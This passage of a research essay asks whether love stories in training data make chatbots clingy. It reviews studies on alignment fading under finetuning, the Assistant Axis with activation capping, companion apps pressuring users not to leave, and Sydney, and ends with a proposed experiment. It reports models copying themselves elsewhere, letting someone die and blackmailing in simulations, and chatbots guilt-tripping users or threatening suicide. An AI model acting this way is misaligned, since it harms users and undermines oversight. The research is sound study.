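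A simpler explanation for the fast deterioration is that training changes a model more when the model gives the text a low probability, as it would a scathing review after training on thousands of glowing ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity theory, similarly identifies examples that clash with the aligned model's predictions as the most likely to undo its alignment. Low probability does not explain why the models ended up worse. But Ji and colleagues trained them on the opposite behaviour, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were returning to what they learned in pretraining or learning something new.

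Training on harmless, unrelated examples is a better test. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) started with two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Other researchers had trained both versions to answer in light of a philosophy of impermanence, aiming to make them less inclined to protect themselves. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained them further on generic instructions paired with Qwen's own answers. The models' misconduct in simulated workplaces, such as letting someone die or copying themselves elsewhere, rose back towards its original level, although nothing in the new examples encouraged it.

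The version that learned the philosophy only from example replies had lost 88% of its improvement at its worst point. The other version lost 39%. It was first trained on documents about the philosophy, a method called model spec midtraining that Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026. Each figure comes from a single training run. The results suggest that training on documents can make a disposition last longer, though these documents explained principles rather than telling stories.

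### What early training leaves behind

*Language Models Resist Alignment* emphasises the amount of data and says little about its order. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which removing pretrained behaviour through post-training was harder than the reverse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of early against late exposure.

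Researchers added short reflections, averaging 53 tokens, to about 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus. In each reflection, an assistant comments in the first person on what it has just read, guided by a written constitution. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, another was trained on the same reflections only during midtraining, and a third was not trained on them at all. All three then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

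When the models faced moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the one with early exposure chose the risky option 18 or 19 percentage points less often than the others. Late exposure gave no such benefit. In smaller models with a fifth as much pretraining, the advantage of early exposure was only 2 to 4 points, so it may grow with scale. Late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

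Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model's values deteriorated, but the models with early exposure stayed ahead. All of them became much easier to jailbreak, and the success rate of one set of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage.

Two features of this experiment limit what it implies about novels. The reflections followed a special marker that also introduced the Assistant's replies in post-training, but nothing in a novel connects its lovers to the Assistant. The improvement on moral dilemmas also depended on post-training with answers written in the voice of the reflections. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead, the early values did not show up in the model's responses to the dilemmas. This fits Vetter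 and colleagues' suggestion that finetuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant.

A few conflicting examples in later training can also override early training, as Baines and colleagues found. They midtrained a model on documents about AI clerks who assign crews to trading ships according to a charter based on fairness. They then finetuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. In later cases where the fair crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the finetuning examples favoured the cheapest crew over the fair one, it followed the charter 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

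Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. A model trained to reason before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Similarly, a chatbot might explain well why users should be free to leave and still try to keep them talking.

Early values survived thousands of chemistry examples in Minder and colleagues' models, while 164 examples were enough to reverse a preference in Baines and colleagues' models. But those 164 examples concerned the same choice that the test measured. Later training probably weakens an old disposition most when it covers the same situation and contradicts it.

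### Where post-training is thin

If so, an old script should have the best chance of surviving in situations that post-training hardly covers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project essay raised this objection, suggesting that chatbots that encourage users' delusions may be falling back on literary manipulators such as Iago. Kutasov and colleagues explain Claude's blackmail similarly. But chatbots could equally encourage delusions because post-training rewarded agreement, so the commenter's example does not settle the matter.

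Baines and colleagues tested the idea more directly by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the finetuning examples. A model trained on documents about all seven followed the missing two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one trained on no documents about them. The gain was smaller in another model (37% against 26%), and it shrank in both when the documents described the missing clauses without examples of anyone following them. Stories consist largely of such examples, so they may be better than essays at teaching behavior that finetuning doesn't cover.

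However, post-training can also weaken behaviour that it doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues taught models eight rules of an invented version of Python, then finetuned them on code that used only four. The models became less likely to follow the other four. A script for parting could therefore fade if post-training leaves it out.

No one seems to have published a count of post-training examples that deal with intimacy, jealousy or parting, so it is hard to say how well post-training covers them. The mixture that Tice and colleagues borrowed from Olmo 3 gives some idea. Its 2.15 million conversations cover safety, science and mathematics, general chat and following instructions. About 150,000 of them, or 7%, come from safety collections, which mainly teach a model when to refuse and how to resist jailbreaks. Such collections are unlikely to include an ordinary goodbye like "I should go to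 bed", because it is not a harmful request.

The format of the training data also matters. Minder and colleagues' post-training conversations and Baines and colleagues' finetuning examples each consist of one message and one reply, so they cannot include a goodbye after an hour of talking about a divorce. Commercial developers presumably use many longer conversations, and Anthropic has written stories about AIs that keep healthy boundaries, but outsiders cannot check how many of these involve a user who wants to leave.

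### Drifting away from the Assistant

The best evidence that the effects of post-training are weaker in emotional conversations comes from work on the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from a model for each of 275 roles, discarded those in which it did not really play the role, and averaged its activations over the rest to get one average per role. They also averaged its activations over answers it gave as itself. The axis is the direction from the average of all the roles to this default Assistant average. It closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most from one another.

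Much of this axis seems to come from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete openings like "My job is to", they more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant.

To see how conversations move a model along the axis, they had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

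The user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77), but it hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (0.10). The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on its previous position. This is unlike a plot in which a character changes gradually and permanently. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought a model back from playing a criminal, so a user who stopped discussing their divorce and asked for help with a spreadsheet would probably get the usual Assistant back.

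A model is more likely to give harmful answers when it is further from the Assistant end, but distance does not guarantee harm. In Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the model's position after a first message and its rate of harmful answers to the next message was between 0.39 and 0.52. Playing an angel moved the model about as far as playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

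Lu and colleagues also limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. At several layers of the network, it changes the activations *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length 1 and τ is 10, the formula leaves a position of 12 unchanged and raises a position of 4 to 10. With τ set near the Assistant's typical position, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

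That figure comes from 1,100 prompts that tried to obtain harmful answers by giving the model a persona, not from conversations with lonely people. The evidence on such conversations is limited to individual cases. In one, a simulated user told Qwen that they would never talk to anyone else again, and it replied, "I will be with you forever". In another, Llama was cautious at first with a user who was growing attached to it, but later said it had never interacted with anyone like them. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with capping, both models stayed supportive but gently suggested contact with other people.

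Lu and colleagues did not trace Qwen's promise to stay forever to any training text. It sounds like a romantic script, and it appeared where the Assistant persona was weakest. Qwen may have learned it from love stories, from roleplay in post-training, or from a general tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to want. The models were fairly small and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so newer ones may drift less.

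### How post-training differs from experience

The fifth prediction holds for models in its simplest form, since later training weakened earlier effects in nearly all of these experiments. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about compassion for animals lost their advantage entirely. But the weakening often has little to do with correction, because training on something else can erode a model's disposition simply by altering the same network. Chemistry examples, for instance, changed how Minder and colleagues' models handled moral dilemmas. A person's belief has to meet some contrary evidence before it weakens, so a chemistry course does not change what a student expects of marriage.

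People also have limited control over what experience teaches them. A partner who dislikes jealousy will object to it, whether or not anyone meant to teach a lesson. A model learns that jealousy is unwelcome only if a developer includes that in its training, and a developer who rewards long conversations may encourage jealousy instead. Post-training can therefore contradict a romantic script, leave it unaddressed or strengthen it.

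This makes the effect of stories easier to correct in models than in people, but also makes the correction easier to undo. If relational behaviour works like the choice of crews, finetuning on a few hundred well-chosen goodbyes could override the influence of many romance novels. A few hundred clingy replies in a companion app's finetuning data could just as easily reverse the correction, and the model might still respond, when asked, that users should feel free to leave.

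## How AI systems behave in relationships, and what else could explain it

Some chatbots try to stop users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often this happens in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They tested 1,200 goodbyes across six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, confidants or romantic partners. GPT-4o played the user, chatting casually for four exchanges and then sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders decided whether the app's reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

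| App | Goodbyes that got a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user with questions (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the character physically held the user back or refused to let them go, and 3% ignored the goodbye. These replies follow quite different relational scripts, from a polite host's "You're leaving already?" to a desperate lover's "I exist solely for you."

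Real users often leave a chatbot without saying goodbye. In three collections of conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in only 12% to 23%, though the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. The users who say goodbye, and so give the app a chance to respond with a message urging them to stay, tend to be those who have talked to it most.

### What general-purpose models do

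In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested whether general-purpose models also encourage attachment. From 53 detailed Reddit posts about chatbot companionship, they identified 31 behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, confiding in it about grief or preferring it to people. They then used three language models to write 368 messages in which a user does one of these things.

Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each answered every message once. Another model, Qwen3, rated the answers for four traits that reinforce companionship (excessive agreement, human-like expressions, efforts to prolong the conversation, and setting the AI above other people) and four that maintain boundaries. An answer maintains a boundary if, for example, it suggests talking to a friend or points out that the chatbot is a program.

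All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. The imbalance was greatest for Gemma and smallest for Phi-4. When a user wrote that only the chatbot truly understood them, Gemma answered that this "brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Claude thanked the user but encouraged them to look after their friendships with people. Every model's rarest kind of reply was one that set the AI above other people.

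The models' behaviour also depended on the subject. Claude was the model most likely to resist being treated as a person when users wrote about love or friendship. But it set as few boundaries as Gemma with users who described loneliness, grief or a hard time, while o3-mini set more boundaries with those users. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable, but this describes Claude much better than o3-mini.

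INTIMA is hard to compare with the farewell study because its charts show the estimated strength of each trait instead of how often a model's replies are clingy, and because none of its 31 behaviours is a goodbye. It also counts follow-up questions as a way of keeping users in the conversation. A question like "Is there anything else I can help with?" does prolong a conversation, but it follows a shop assistant's script.

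### Companions that resist a break-up

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some participants had used companion apps, and others had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

Several AI companions pushed the relationship forward themselves. One more or less proposed marriage at an imaginary playground. Another climbed into the user's bed in a scene where the user had put himself in a separate room. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

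The most extreme case involved a chatbot that another user had based on a character from a novel. In the novel, which the woman who dated the chatbot had not read, the character has a mental illness. The chatbot told her to change her dress before a party, and when she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. The model may have learned this behaviour from the novel. But the creator's description of the character could have included it, or the model could have filled in a thin description with what it had learned about jealous boyfriends in general.

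Chen and Hiniker write that AI companions are "designed" to hold on to users. Companies certainly have an incentive to do this. One participant's companion blocked her whenever they argued, and she used up her free messages winning it back, so she had to pay for more. However, the study did not examine how any company built its product, and a sample of 16 volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, cannot show how common such behaviour is.

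### Giving a model a romantic role

Developers can assign a model the role of romantic partner with one sentence in its system prompt. Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, gave five Llama models prompts such as "Adopt the identity of my husband, and I am your wife". They then tested the models' word associations, the emotions the models named in response to abusive or controlling behaviour, and whether a user could talk the models out of recognising such behaviour as abusive or controlling.

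The last test is the most relevant to relational behaviour. The model read about a situation, such as a person apologising to their partner despite having done nothing wrong, and had to say whether it was controlling. In some versions, the user suggested the right answer or the wrong one. Llama 3 models playing a husband or boyfriend followed these suggestions much more than the same models with no role, while those playing a wife or girlfriend followed them less than the male characters did. Grogan and colleagues had expected the female characters to be more compliant. Llama 2 models followed suggestions less in a romantic role than without one, but their results are less reliable because one of them left almost 90% of the questions about abuse unanswered.

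The models' choice of emotions sometimes followed gender stereotypes. The largest Llama 3 model named anger in response to abuse more often when playing a husband or boyfriend than in the other roles, but Grogan and colleagues found no significant overall tendency to choose stereotyped emotions. If models simply reproduced the dominant men and yielding women of some romance novels, the results should have been more consistent.

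The experiment shows that giving a model a romantic role changes its answers without any change to its training. It is less clear that the romance itself is responsible, because the comparison models had no system prompt. Another role, such as the user's accountant, might also have changed the answers.

### Romance that users ask for

On Character.AI, users write descriptions of characters, and a language model plays the characters for anyone who wants to chat. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.8 million of these descriptions and analysed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random.

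| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

In most of the unequal relationships, the character has the power, for example as the user's boss, a prince or a celebrity. Of the popular descriptions that mention gender, 87% include a man. Of all the popular characters, 8% belong to the mafia or another criminal gang. One description reads in part, "Clingy. Likes holding you close. Flirty, especially with you. Obsessive". A chatbot that begs the user to stay because of this description is following its creator's instructions. However, Kieserman and colleagues studied only the descriptions, not how the characters behaved in conversation.

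Fan fiction and erotica made up much of the fiction that users requested from ChatGPT in the WildChat conversations. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Some had the model write variations on the same story for months. If a company trained on its own chat logs without limiting how much came from each user, a few hundred heavy users could be the source of most of the romance in that data.

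### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It also said its name was Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

No one has established the cause. The training text probably included love stories, some of them about machines that fall in love. Roose had also talked to the chatbot for two hours and asked about its hidden desires, and Microsoft had given it instructions that users were not supposed to see. Any of these could have contributed, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which did. Outsiders can no longer rerun the conversation with the same model under different conditions.

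### What else could produce a possessive reply

An AI system's reply can sound like a romance novel even if romance novels in its training data didn't cause it. Sydney is an extreme example of this problem. At least seven causes are plausible, and each would leave different evidence.

**Stories in the training data.** If stories are responsible, a model trained on more of them should produce more clingy replies, other things being equal. The wording of a reply is weaker evidence. One reply in the farewell study was "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\*". Putting actions between asterisks is much more common in online role-play than in ordinary text messages. This suggests the influence of some kind of fiction, though the model could have picked up the format from role-play in its post-training or from the description of its character.

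Chatbots that beg users to stay could also be imitating real people, who do the same and often describe it on forums. To test whether fiction is the source, researchers could compare chatbots' goodbyes with those in novels and in transcripts of phone calls. Real goodbyes are mostly small talk and repeated byes, so a sudden confession as the user leaves would suggest a literary source.

**Text about earlier chatbots.** Declarations of love by Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, have been online since 2023, as have many users' screenshots of their AI companions. A later model could learn from them that chatbots fall in love, much as Claude 4 probably picked up a deceptive persona from published transcripts. Researchers could test this by training one model on a corpus that includes such text and another on the same corpus without it, then comparing the two. They could also have the same model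 play a human friend and an AI friend, since text about chatbots should mainly affect how it plays the AI.

System prompts are the easiest cause to test, because researchers can change the instructions and keep the same model. This was not possible in the farewell study. PolyBuzz and Flourish may differ in their models, training, characters and instructions, so the gap between 59% and 0% can't be attributed to any one of these. Running every app's instructions on one model would show how much of the gap they account for. Even if the instructions matter, a model can follow an instruction to be a devoted boyfriend only if it has already learned what devoted boyfriends do.

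A chatbot's behavior in a relationship may follow the user's lead. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots and found that users do much to sustain these relationships by designing the partner's personality, refining their prompts and keeping up daily rituals. Pang and colleagues argue that the chatbot amplifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. Models also drift away from the Assistant persona in emotional conversations. But the user's affection is unlikely to explain the results of the farewell study, in which GPT-4o chatted casually for only four exchanges. A direct test would be to send the same goodbye after an affectionate conversation and after a neutral one.

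**Training for approval or engagement.** De Freitas and colleagues found that a clingy chatbot can keep people talking longer. They had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing". All five manipulative tactics in the experiment kept people longer. Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. A company that rewarded its model for longer conversations could therefore teach it to cling even if the training data contained no love stories.

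Rewarding approval may have a related effect. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed severe signs, but these were more common when people discussed relationships. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next, which is closer to the role of a scheming best friend than a lover. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average.

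Neither result shows that approval or engagement caused any particular chatbot to cling. A developer could check by measuring how often the chatbot clings after each stage of post-training, or by testing whether the system that scores replies during training gives a pleading goodbye a higher score than a gracious one. The outcome the developer rewarded would also matter. In the last of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app, so rewarding extra minutes of use might encourage such goodbyes, while rewarding months of continued use might not.

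**Training data on other subjects.** Ye and colleagues found 1,279 small datasets that made a model act distressed. One looked like ordinary answers to everyday questions, but a model finetuned on it apologized repeatedly when criticized. A model that acts needy when a user says goodbye could also have learned this from data that seems unrelated. Researchers could check by retraining the model without the suspected dataset.

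These causes can also work together. A model may learn from novels what a jealous lover says, its system prompt may include an instruction to play one, and rewards for engagement may make it play the role more often. Removing any one of the three might then stop the behaviour, so it would be wrong to call one of them the real cause. It is more useful to measure how much the rate of clinging changes when only the stories change.

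### The missing experiment

Nobody has published an experiment that answers this. Such an experiment would require at least four versions of a model, identical except for a small part of their pretraining text.

| Version | Text that differs |
|---|---|
| Clinging stories | Love stories in which someone resists a parting and the plot rewards it |
| Letting-go stories | The same stories, with the partings rewritten so that the character accepts them |
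| Clinging non-fiction | Memoirs, letters and forum posts with as many clinging partings |
| Ordinary text | Web pages on unrelated subjects |

All four sets would contain the same number of tokens. Readers who did not know the study's purpose would rate how emotional samples from the first three were, so that the researchers could match those sets. Otherwise, a difference between stories and non-fiction might only mean that the stories were more emotional.

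Adding romance to a corpus that already contains plenty might change little, so the researchers should repeat the comparison after removing as much relationship fiction from the corpus as they can.

To test whether resemblance matters, researchers would vary which character is clingy. They could give the same dialogue to a lover, a best friend who gives advice, or an AI companion, changing only the narration to fit. If the Assistant learns most from characters like itself, the friend and the AI should affect it more than the lover.

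Every version would then go through the same post-training, which would include no romantic role-play and no rewards for long conversations. The researchers would test the models before and after post-training. They would test the base models with documents formatted as dialogues.

In the tests, some users should say goodbye after an hour of work on a spreadsheet and others after an hour of talking about a divorce. Some users would instead mention a month away from the app or a plan to confide in a friend, to distinguish a farewell script from a goal of continued contact. Others would have an ordinary conversation without leaving, because possessiveness might also show up as questions about who else the user has been talking to. The main tests would use no system prompt, and a second set would use the instructions of a typical companion app.

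Coders who don't know which model wrote each reply could score the replies for the six tactics from the farewell study. They should score warmth separately, since "I enjoyed this, sleep well" is affectionate but lets the user leave. A routine offer of further help should not count as clinging.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Clinging stories produce more clinging than the other three versions | Fiction adds something to the script |
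| Clinging stories and clinging non-fiction both produce more than letting-go stories, by similar amounts | The script matters, but the genre does not |
| Both sets of stories produce more than ordinary text, by similar amounts | Love stories encourage clinging however their partings go |
| A difference in the base models disappears after post-training | Post-training overrides the stories |
| A difference appears only with a companion app's instructions | The model has learned the script but does not use it as the Assistant |

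If all the versions behaved the same, the tests might be too insensitive to detect a difference. To check, the researchers should finetune one more copy directly on clinging replies. If the tests missed the change in that copy too, finding no difference between the others would be very weak evidence that they behave the same.

### How many goodbyes and how many models

Suppose the letting-go stories produce a model that clings in 10% of goodbyes, and the clinging stories produce one that clings in 15%. On the scale of Cohen's *h*, this is a difference of only 0.15. The number of goodbyes needed from each model is approximately

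*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₂ is 0.15. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or 683 goodbyes per model after rounding up. They should be 683 different goodbyes, because 683 replies to "good night" would reveal only how the model responds to "good night". Each model should get the same set.

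A chatbot can answer 683 messages in minutes, so this part is quick. But the calculation compares only two particular models, and it doesn't establish that the stories made them different, because training involves chance. Developers start a network with random numbers and shuffle its training text, and a number called the seed determines both. Two models trained on identical text with different seeds can behave differently. When Ye and colleagues repeated their finetuning, they found that some of their datasets no longer produced the side effect.

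Suppose chance in training makes the rate of clinging vary from one run to the next with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two single models then has a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points. Even if the stories had no effect, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a gap of 5 points or more. Testing each model on a million goodbyes would measure the gap more precisely but would not show whether the stories caused it.

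The remedy is to train each version several times and treat each training run, not each reply, as one observation. With 683 goodbyes per run, the variance of the difference between two runs is

2 × 0.03² + 0.09/683 + 0.1275/683 ≈ 0.0021

The first term comes from the seeds and makes up about 85% of the total. With this much variation, the researchers would need about eight runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the shift from 10% to 15%. Increasing the number of goodbyes to 10,000 per run would only reduce this to seven. The 3-point figure is a guess, so a pilot study should first train one version several times and measure the real variation.

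Running each of the four versions eight times would produce 32 models. If each took about 20,000 hours of computing, as Tice and colleagues' small models did, the full experiment would take about 640,000 hours, not counting any tests of resemblance. Pretraining one model, making 32 copies and adding the different texts in midtraining would take much less computing. However, the copies would share all the chance effects of their early training, and text can have a larger effect when it comes late in training. This smaller experiment could show whether love stories can make a chatbot clingy, but it might overestimate the effect of novels scattered through an ordinary corpus.
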